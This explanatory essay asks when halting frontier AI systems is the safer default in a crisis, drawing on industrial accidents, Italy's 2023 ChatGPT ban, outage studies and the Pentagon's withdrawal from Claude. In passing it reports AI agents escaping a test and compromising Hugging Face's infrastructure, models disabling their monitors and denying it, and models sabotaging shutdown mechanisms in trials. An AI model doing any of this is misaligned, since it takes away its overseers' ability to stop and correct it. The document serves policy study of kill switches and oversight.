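# When Halting Frontier AI Is Not the Safe Default in a Crisis

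## What a default is, and when stopping makes things safer

In an AI crisis, the default is whatever happens if nobody reaches a decision in time. People who build, sell or regulate advanced AI systems sometimes have to make decisions about them quickly, such as when a tester watches a model do something it should not be able to do, or a government learns that users have found a way past a model's safeguards. Quite often nobody decides in time, because the evidence is thin or the people with authority disagree.

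Here, halting means ending or suspending an AI activity, whether that is one task, one feature, a whole model or a training run. Halting is often the safe default, as many people assume, but sometimes that assumption is badly wrong. Engineers of chemical plants and railways worked out why long before anyone worried about AI.

Most software runs until someone intervenes, so its default is to continue, but engineers can design systems that stop unless told to keep running. Much of the current discussion concerns "kill switches", the political name for a power or mechanism to shut down an AI system in an emergency. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests a data-centre chip that stops working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Axios' *The scramble to build AI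 kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a related idea from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for a chip that runs only with valid authorisation. If the authorities sent nothing, an AI system on such chips would stop, whereas one on ordinary chips would keep running.

The result of a stalled decision also depends on the kind of decision. A training decision is about whether a developer should start, continue or suspend building or testing a model. Suppose a company has promised to halt development if a model becomes able to copy itself to other machines unaided, a threshold that *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives as an example. If the test results are ambiguous and the committee cannot agree, the training run continues unless doubt counts as a breach under the company's rule.

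A deployment decision is about whether to release, restrict or withdraw a model that people outside the developer use. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026), so it withdrew both models from everyone.

An escalation decision is about whether to pass a problem to a higher authority or move to a broader, more disruptive measure. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test at OpenAI and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face halted the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to Perez, OpenAI established four days later that the agents were its own. Anyone at OpenAI who noticed something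 odd early on would have had to choose between reporting it and treating it as noise, which would have left the agents running.

### The case for stopping

Stopping gives people time to find out what is wrong. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second crash and before anyone had determined the cause. The fault turned out to lie in flight-control software and its interaction with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process. The regulator ended the grounding only in November 2020, after it had specified the fixes. If the regulator had waited to understand the fault before grounding the aircraft, airlines would have kept carrying passengers on it.

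Stops are also usually reversible, while some of the harms they guard against are not. If a stop proves to be a mistake, the operator can switch the system back on. Anthropic had its withdrawn models back in service worldwide by July 1, less than three weeks after the order. Reversibility is a strong argument for stopping, but a stop can do harm that outlasts it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout of 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

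The people who first notice a misbehaving AI system rarely know how far the trouble has spread, and a halt can also limit it while they investigate. Waiting for proof is an especially poor alternative with AI. Perez points to experiments in which models disabled the mechanisms that monitored them and then denied having done so. If a system can tamper with the evidence against it, proof may become harder to find as the stakes rise, and a rule of continuing until the system is proven dangerous would in effect let it keep running.

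Finally, most of the pressures are against stopping. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that companies would lack the incentive to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because shutting down would harm their competitiveness and operations. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that commercial incentives push companies to prioritise advances over safeguards. People also carry on for reasons other than money. Airline pilots on an unstable approach to a runway must break off and go around, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, even though their own lives are at stake. The record with AI looks similar. In Perez's study of past AI incidents, nobody stopped the system in roughly four out of five cases. If people are this strongly inclined to carry on, a presumption in favour of stopping corrects for that bias.

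So the presumption in favor of stopping should prevail when the considerations are evenly balanced, and probably also in some cases where they lean towards continuing. But these arguments all depend on the stopped system being harmless.

### What happens when a machine stops

Engineers call a system's condition a "safe state" if people can leave the system that way without it causing further harm. The safe state may or may not be "off". A fail-safe design shuts down harmlessly after a fault. A fail-operational design keeps a basic service running after a fault, because shutting down would itself do harm. For example, a driverless car in the fast lane of a motorway should not cut its own steering when its computer has a fault. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, distinguishes four kinds of interruption that show where each design belongs.

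An escalator is a simple case. The danger is visible, anyone may press the red button, and pressing it normally makes riders safer. Off is the safe state, or nearly so, though an emergency stop is abrupt and can make people fall, so ordinary stops use a gentler "glide". Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Failing to stop an escalator in an emergency is the more serious error. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another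 rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

A process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, is another matter. The running process is what keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so halting it abruptly can remove the controls and leave the hazard. The Seveso disaster of 1976, at a small plant north of Milan, shows the sequence:

1. Italian law required the plant to shut down for the weekend, so the operators stopped a batch of chemicals before its final step, a distillation, was complete.
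2. Other parts of the site were closing too. The load on the site's steam turbine dropped, and its exhaust steam, which heated the reactor, rose from a normal 190 °C to around 300 °C. The operators had no instrument that showed this.
3. The steam overheated the reactor wall above the level of the liquid.
4. The operators shut off the steam and the stirrer, as they normally would. The hot wall went on heating the top layer of the mixture, and with the stirrer off nothing spread that heat through the rest.
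5. The top layer passed 180 °C, at which the mixture began to decompose and give off heat of its own. Earlier tests had put the danger point 50 degrees higher.
6. Seven hours after the stop the reaction ran away, a relief valve opened, and some six tonnes of chemicals, including highly toxic dioxin, came down over 18 square kilometres.

Nobody at Seveso was reckless in the ordinary sense. They stopped, on schedule, at the wrong point.

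The industry therefore designs the shutdown in advance as a sequence. When sensors detect that a threshold has been crossed, an automatic system closes valves in a set order until the plant reaches a defined safe state. Commonly, a loss of power or signal also drives the process to that state, so the plant is still fail-safe, but only because somebody worked out what "safe" means for that particular reaction. Even then, someone or something has to recognise the danger. In 2014, staff at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed alarms to a familiar plumbing problem, and the gas release killed four workers.

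Shutdowns remain risky even with good procedures. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, warns in its *Safety Digest* that starting and stopping a unit is significantly more hazardous than normal running. Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'* cites a 2010 study led by ExxonMobil, which found that half of process safety incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The figure combines several kinds of event, and startups appear to be the worst of them, but a pause carries that risk too because it ends with a startup.

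A train that stops can endanger people on other trains. Railway signals divide the line into stretches and allow only one train at a time into each. If a train breaks down partway along a stretch and the signals fail to register it, its own passengers are safe for the moment, but the train behind is moving fast, needs a long distance to brake, and has a driver who believes the line is clear. The 1898 rules of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard at the rear of the stopped train to go back along the track for at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If he received no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal, so his default was to stop.

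On a modern train, what a passenger alarm does by default depends on where the train is. If someone pulls it at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can brake at once or wait until the train reaches a platform and people can get off safely. The drawback of this fail-operational design is that people who pull an alarm expect something to happen. On a smoke-filled London Underground train at Holland Park station in 2013, the alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it. They saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

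A stopped train can also be a hazard. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to supply the air. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.

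The last kind of interruption Perez discusses is halting agentic AI, which shares difficulties with both the plant and the railway. A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to close each one in turn. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the firm that runs the servers can each stop part of the system, but none of them can stop all of it. Halting an agent also does not repair the damage it has done. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates electricity deprives a country's desalination plants of power. Switching off the agent does not restart the plants, and the drinking water supply takes days to recover.

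Agents may also resist being shut down. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The set-up was artificial, and in a benchmark of realistic, benign situations, models resisted shutdown in only about 16% of cases. A model acts only through the ordinary software around it, so an operator can respond to resistance by revoking that software's passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model outputs.

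Whether an AI system should be fail-safe or fail-operational therefore depends mostly on what people have connected to it. An operator can shut off a recipe chatbot without replacing it, but a model that helps run a water supply needs a fallback, meaning a weaker model, an older system or a manual procedure that takes over when the operator shuts the model off.

### Stopping part of a system

The choice is rarely between everything and nothing. An early catalogue of the options comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In rising order of severity, roughly, a developer can:

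- block particular users or groups, or admit only approved ones;
- limit how often people can use the model, for instance by capping prompts per hour;
- remove features, for instance by filtering dangerous outputs or preventing the model from setting its own sub-goals;
- restrict uses, by prohibiting high-stakes applications or cutting the model off from the web and other tools;
- shut the model down, which ranges from pulling it from the market to destroying it.

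O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the list with two invented cases. In one, agents built on a company's model run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company caps prompts per hour for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, which makes the agents much less useful. In the other, a rival's powerful model leaks, and people use it to mass-produce jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The company considers keeping approved customers online, but attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws its own model altogether. A narrow stop like the first is better than a full one only while the danger stays within the part that has been stopped.

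The 2023 list assumes that the developer controls access to the model, and it states that it does not work for models whose weights anyone can download. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published in November by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts stops by "intervention level", from chips and data centres up to software and networks. Each level has an owner who can carry out the stop, and who may not be the model's developer. Each level also offers narrow and broad actions. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The paper recommends looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may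 require several broader measures at once, and more coordination.

Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. Blunter tools, such as cutting grid power, are not always reliable. Colgan and colleagues note that on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

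### A simple test

This suggests weighing the harm that stopping would prevent against the harm it would cause. Let p be the chance that the alarm is true, L the loss if it is true and the activity continues, and C the harm done by stopping. Let R be the residual loss, the part of L that would happen even after the stop, for instance because other models can do the same thing.

Continuing costs pL on average. Stopping costs C for certain, plus pR. So stopping is safer when pL is greater than pR + C, or, rearranged, when

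p(L − R) > C.

The table applies this to an alarm with a 2% chance of being true. The figures are illustrative and in arbitrary units of harm. Stopping is safer when p exceeds the value in the last column.

| Situation | L | R | C | p(L − R) | Safer choice | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap stop that prevents all the harm | 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 20 | Stop | 0.5% |
| Other models can do most of the same harm | 1,000 | 900 | 5 | 2 | Continue | 5% |
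| Many people depend on the system | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 20 | Continue | 5% |
| The same system, with a fallback | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 20 | Stop | 1% |
| Possible catastrophe, no fallback | 100,000 | 0 | 50 | 2,000 | Stop | 0.05% |

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a stop. In the top row, 49 in 50 such alarms are false, and stopping is still right. The fallback doesn't reduce the danger itself, but it makes stopping the right choice because stopping then does little harm. Where the possible loss is large enough, even a stop that does great harm and has no fallback is clearly justified, which is the best argument for the presumption in favor of stopping.

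The same arithmetic can be used to compare a full stop with a partial one. In the top row's case, switching off a single feature might do only 1 unit of harm but still leave a loss of 100 if the alarm is true. Its average harm would then be 3 (2% of 100, plus 1), compared with 5 for the full stop and 20 for carrying on. The full stop becomes the better choice if the chance that the alarm is true rises above 4%.

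The test works badly in some of the cases that matter most, because often nobody knows p, even roughly. For example, there are no real-world base rates for how often AI systems resist shutdown. The break-even column helps a little, since it is easier to judge whether a chance is above 0.05% than to say what it is, but two competent people's estimates can still differ by a factor of a hundred. Defaults make this harder because someone has to set them before an alarm sounds, so the relevant p is the share of all alarms of that type that will turn out to be true.

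The formula also relies on an average, which treats recoverable and irreversible losses alike and leaves out what investigators might learn during a short stop. Accounting for either would strengthen the case for stopping. But if L can grow without limit, even a flimsy story about catastrophe will justify any stop.

Lastly, the formula adds up costs and benefits that fall on different people. A developer that stops bears much of C through lost customers, while strangers would bear most of L, so a developer that counts only its own costs and benefits will stop too rarely. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but not for an outage, has the opposite bias. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that in some industries a shutdown could itself cost lives. The people who died would probably not be the ones the stop was meant to protect, so a positive total does not establish that stopping is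 fair.

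## Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban and later outages

C, the harm that a stop itself does, is often the hardest part of that formula to estimate. People who want a model kept running have a reason to exaggerate this harm, and a regulator who has never relied on a model may assume it is close to zero. Better evidence comes from occasions when people lost a model without warning. Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, four months after OpenAI launched it. Technical faults have since taken ChatGPT offline many times, and economists have measured how its users' behaviour changed.

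### How Italy lost ChatGPT and got it back

On March 30, 2023, the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, 2023). The Garante restated its reasons in *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), including that ChatGPT gave out inaccurate personal information and had no age check, although OpenAI intended the service for people over 13.

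The order concerned data and did not require OpenAI to switch anything off. But a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day.

According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante's president issued the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases, and the authority ratified it at a meeting on April 8. This is one way to deal with a stalled decision, because a single official can stop the activity first and the others can reverse it later. If the rules had required a vote beforehand, ChatGPT might have kept running in Italy for another week.

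From then on the default was that ChatGPT stayed off. On April 12 the authority published its conditions for lifting the order, in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet them. OpenAI had to:

- publish a clear notice explaining how it used personal data;
- ask users in Italy to declare their age;
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, have false information about them corrected or deleted;
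- let them object to OpenAI using their data to train its models;
- rely on consent or "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for that training, instead of a contract with the user.

The Garante gave OpenAI longer for the hardest requirement, setting a September 30 deadline for a system that could verify users' ages rather than just ask for them. So OpenAI had not fixed everything when the authority lifted the order on April 28, as ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Insisting on age verification first could have kept ChatGPT offline for months.

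It is still unclear whether the alarm was correct. The Garante later fined OpenAI, but a Rome court annulled that decision on jurisdictional grounds. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken European privacy law.

### What programmers lost

The ban was useful to economists because everyone in Italy lost ChatGPT at once, for reasons that had nothing to do with their work, while similar people in nearby countries kept it. The standard method is called difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change in Italy after the ban and subtract the change elsewhere over the same days:

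effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before).

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. Researchers used data from GitHub, a site that programmers use to store and share code and that timestamps every public action.

The first result came out within three weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days. That figure covers only "releases", finished versions of a program that other people can install, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On a given day about 2.4% of those users published a release, and the ban lowered this by about 1.2 percentage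 points, or about twelve developers in a thousand. Their total activity did not change measurably, nor did that of users who listed no organisation. The effect on releases was gone from the third business day.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers had lost the time looking for ways round the block. On the first working day of the ban, Italian Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The average rise over the working week was about 21 points. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by nearly a tenth. Evasion on this scale makes a stop less disruptive for users, but also less effective. Anyone who got round the block kept giving OpenAI their data, which was part of what the Garante wanted to prevent, so this continued data collection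 counts towards R, the residual loss.

A year later the same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and covered four working days on either side of the ban. It mainly measured whether a developer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, rather than releases. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output, but users became less likely to close "issues", which are bug reports and requests on a project. The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, roughly a third of the 1.4% average.

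The average combines different effects for less and more experienced users. Users who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The gain shrank over the following days. More experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues.

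Kreitmeir and Raschky think losing ChatGPT may have helped beginners because its answers had been misleading them. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. They also suggest that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. Either way, ChatGPT in early 2023 was far worse at programming than current models are, so it would be unwise to expect the same benefit from withdrawing one today.

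*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about beginners. The study followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Italian developers' output, counted as new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Output fell most among less experienced developers. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

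Bonabi and colleagues attribute the conflict to the earlier study's four-day window, which they consider too short to capture how software gets written. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own weekly figures show output 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban, which includes the days on which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect. The papers also use different comparison countries and measure output differently. A developer who makes three changes in a day instead of five counts as less productive on Bonabi and colleagues' measure but not on Kreitmeir and Raschky's main one, although Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar findings when they used counts. The evidence probably best supports an average drop in Italian programmers' public output of between nothing measurable and about 6%, with a recovery once the ban ended.

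That is an average over all developers, including many who may never have used ChatGPT. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, lists this among the limits of the Kreitmeir and Raschky study, along with the short ban and the use of VPNs. The averaging matters a good deal for the size of C. If, to take an illustrative figure, a third of Italian developers were using ChatGPT and the rest lost nothing, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 19% for each user.

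The ban appears to have affected share prices more than programmers' output. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms with more exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. Four weeks without a chatbot can hardly explain a gap that large. Shareholders may have feared a longer ban or further bans, so an open-ended stop may do damage by raising fears that a published end date would prevent.

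### What outages show

Outages are shorter than bans and come without warning, which makes them more like an automatic shutdown. Much of the research on them is about share trading, because exchanges record the time of every trade to a fraction of a second.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. They studied eight major outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. According to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. Chong compares this with a fall of 3 to 7% on the first day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers. These figures do not show that ChatGPT is more essential than electricity, because the power cut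 affected so few customers, whereas the outages hit ChatGPT's users everywhere.

Trading fell markedly about 30 minutes after an outage began, not immediately. Investors were apparently using ChatGPT to digest news rather than to place orders, so they could keep trading for a while on what they already knew. For work like this, a stop of a few minutes does almost no harm, while a stop of two hours does some. C therefore depends on how long the stop lasts, and it may not grow at a steady rate.

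A ChatGPT outage may even do more good than harm. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares each five-minute interval of 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trading by small private investors fell by 5.6% during the outages, but the market worked better. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 2.5%, volatility fell by 9%, and the part of volatility common to the whole market fell by more than a quarter. The paper's explanation is that people who ask the same chatbot get similar answers and then make the same mistakes at the same time.

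Cheng and colleagues also saw prices move less during outages, but they read this as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading. They found that ChatGPT made share prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* likewise links outages to prices that absorb news more slowly. The researchers disagree about whether the missing trades were good ones, but none of them suggests that a few hours without ChatGPT endangered the market.

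In a small diary study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to go without language models for four working days. Participants put tasks off, settled for rougher writing, and underestimated how long their work would take. One, a private English teacher, had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Several said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own. The study probably understates the disruption, because people with urgent work could choose not to take part. One participant said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week.

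Interruptions are now routine. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives figures from Downdetector, a site where users report service problems. Users filed almost no reports about Claude in early 2025 and 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026. They filed about 68,000 about ChatGPT on a single day, December 2, 2025, although its typical daily number of reports fell by nearly half between April 2025 and April 2026. These counts rise with the number of users as well as the number of faults, and they do not measure how serious the consequences were.

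### Inconvenience and danger

All of this evidence concerns work that can wait. A late software release or a postponed share purchase is a setback, but it doesn't injure anyone. None of these studies documents physical harm from losing access to a model, but none was designed to detect it. They measured code, share trading and people's accounts of their working day, so they can't show that a sudden stop would be harmless in a hospital or a power station.

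*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes growing use of frontier AI in operations that support energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance. It argues that organisations are adopting the technology faster than they are learning to check it. Some of this use is what the review calls "shadow AI", where staff use a model without approval or any record. An organisation whose staff do this does not know what it would lose if the model became unavailable.

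But people can use an AI assistant without relying on it for urgent work. Thapa and colleagues give the example of an electricity-grid operator whose assistant sorts incidents, helps plan maintenance and advises on operating decisions. If the assistant vanished on an ordinary day, the engineers would still have their control room and manuals but would work more slowly. During a blackout, that delay could matter. Losing an assistant that could operate switches itself would be more serious, since it might disappear halfway through a sequence of switching operations.

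Losing a model is dangerous when the work cannot wait and nobody else can do it in time. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters can send them late. A hospital that uses one to decide which emergency patient a doctor sees first cannot postpone the decision. A nurse can take over if the hospital still employs enough nurses who know how, but that tends to become less likely as the hospital keeps using the model.

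### How dependence grows

When the Garante acted, Italians had been using ChatGPT for four months at most. Hardly anyone had had time to forget how to work without it, so they could go back to the methods they had used in November 2022. The harm measured in 2023 is therefore likely to be less than a similar ban would cause today.

People can lose skills when they rely on language models. All ten diary-keepers told Oh and colleagues that this reliance had impeded their learning, and one described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Bonabi and colleagues did find that ChatGPT helped developers take up new programming languages, but they counted a language as acquired once a developer had used it in a project, which someone can do with a chatbot's help without being able to manage alone. People with access to a model may well attempt a wider range of work while becoming less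 able to do that work when the model is unavailable.

Staff cuts are harder to reverse than rusty skills. Suppose a bank has twenty people checking suspicious payments, and a model lets it manage with four. If the bank loses the model, those four may be competent, but they can do only a fifth of the work. The bank formally has a manual fallback, which may even look adequate for the first hour, but each day of the outage adds four-fifths of a day's payments to the backlog, and the bank cannot hire and train sixteen people in a week.

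When one service fails, a person can switch to another, just as one of Oh and colleagues' participants usually switched from ChatGPT to Grok when she wanted a second view. This works less well if most people use the same service, because the others may not have room for them all. ChatGPT accounted for 77% of traffic to the sixty most popular generative AI tools in April 2025, according to an estimate cited by He. Financial regulators have taken an interest in this concentration, partly because of a risk that exists even while the models are working. The bodies that He lists, including the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England, warn that investors who all consult the same few models may buy and sell together. If one of those models fails, most of its users lose the tool at once.

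Two services that seem separate can also share a weak point in their underlying systems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of the incidents it covered at Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 high-severity incidents in systems that run language models, and recommended switching automatically to working equipment when something breaks. That helps only if the replacement does not depend on the part that failed. Thapa and colleagues make the same point about essential services, where organisations that look independent can fail together if they share a model, cloud provider or source of updates.

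In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web, disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. This affected firms that used ChatGPT even if they had no contract with Cloudflare and had never heard of it. Other products also depend on OpenAI's models. During the Italian ban, programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, because OpenAI had responded to the Garante's order by blocking only ChatGPT. If OpenAI had withdrawn the underlying models instead, Copilot and any other product that relied on them could have stopped as well. A developer that halts a model may not know who depends on its customers' products.

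## The Pentagon's phased withdrawal from Claude

The US military began using Claude in 2024, and on February 27, 2026, the government ordered it to stop. The order arose from a dispute over terms of use, not a malfunction, and was separate from the export-control order against the same company in June. The case is therefore weak evidence about how to handle a dangerous fault, but it shows how long a large institution takes to stop using a model its work relies on.

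### The dispute and the order

The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military permitted foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

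According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon answered that no supplier should "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

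Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", as the Defense Department now calls itself. Hegseth then told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic at once, though the company was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months "to allow for a seamless transition".

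The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. The statute that Hegseth cited defines this as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, justified the designation in a four-page memo, which said that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The Pentagon's stated fear of a sudden stop also explains why it did not switch Claude off immediately.

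### A day for some agencies, months for the military

Most civilian agencies acted within days. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys software for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform the same day, and the federal personnel office blocked access. The Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended it by March 3, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of that week. These agencies did not take the six months that Trump's wording could be read as giving to any agency already using Claude.

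Some agencies worked out how they depended on Claude only after deciding to stop using it. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on March 2 it instructed staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which would be the first step in an orderly withdrawal. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause any work that used Claude. Nobody seems to have measured how much disruption these abrupt stops caused.

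Until shortly before the order, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The United States began strikes on Iran the same weekend, and two sources told CBS News that the military used Claude in them. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses classified data. McNamee, citing The Washington Post, says Maven provided real-time targeting and ranked targets in the Iran campaign. The Post's sources expected the military to keep using Claude there until a replacement arrived.

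Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

In a memo of March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same period to stop using them on Pentagon work. A unit could keep Claude longer only for critical operations where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), and it had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. CBS News reported that only Davies could grant these exemptions.

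The default changed on a fixed date. Until that deadline, a unit could keep Claude without doing anything, but afterward it had to remove Claude even if its request for an exemption was still unanswered.

According to Breaking Defense (2026), Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27 and Davies' 180 days on September 2, but on April 2 Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180-day count and moved the deadline to September 29.

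### What replacement required

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that the technical work of replacing Claude takes minutes, but retraining the people who have come to rely on it takes much longer. An analyst who has used one model for a year has some sense of when to distrust it, and has to learn that again for the next one.

Before that, the Pentagon has to approve the replacement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the procedure for Claude, which gives an idea of the work involved:

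1. The company obtains security clearance for classified work. Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting.
2. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the security of each new model.
3. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people.
4. The Pentagon approves the model for operational use.

The last three steps apply again to every new version, because developers replace a model outright instead of patching it like ordinary software.

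In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Parts of the military moved faster. A Marine Corps colonel said on March 20 that the Corps would not be using Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, and that Maven had done so "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

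By October 5, a little over seven months after the order, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

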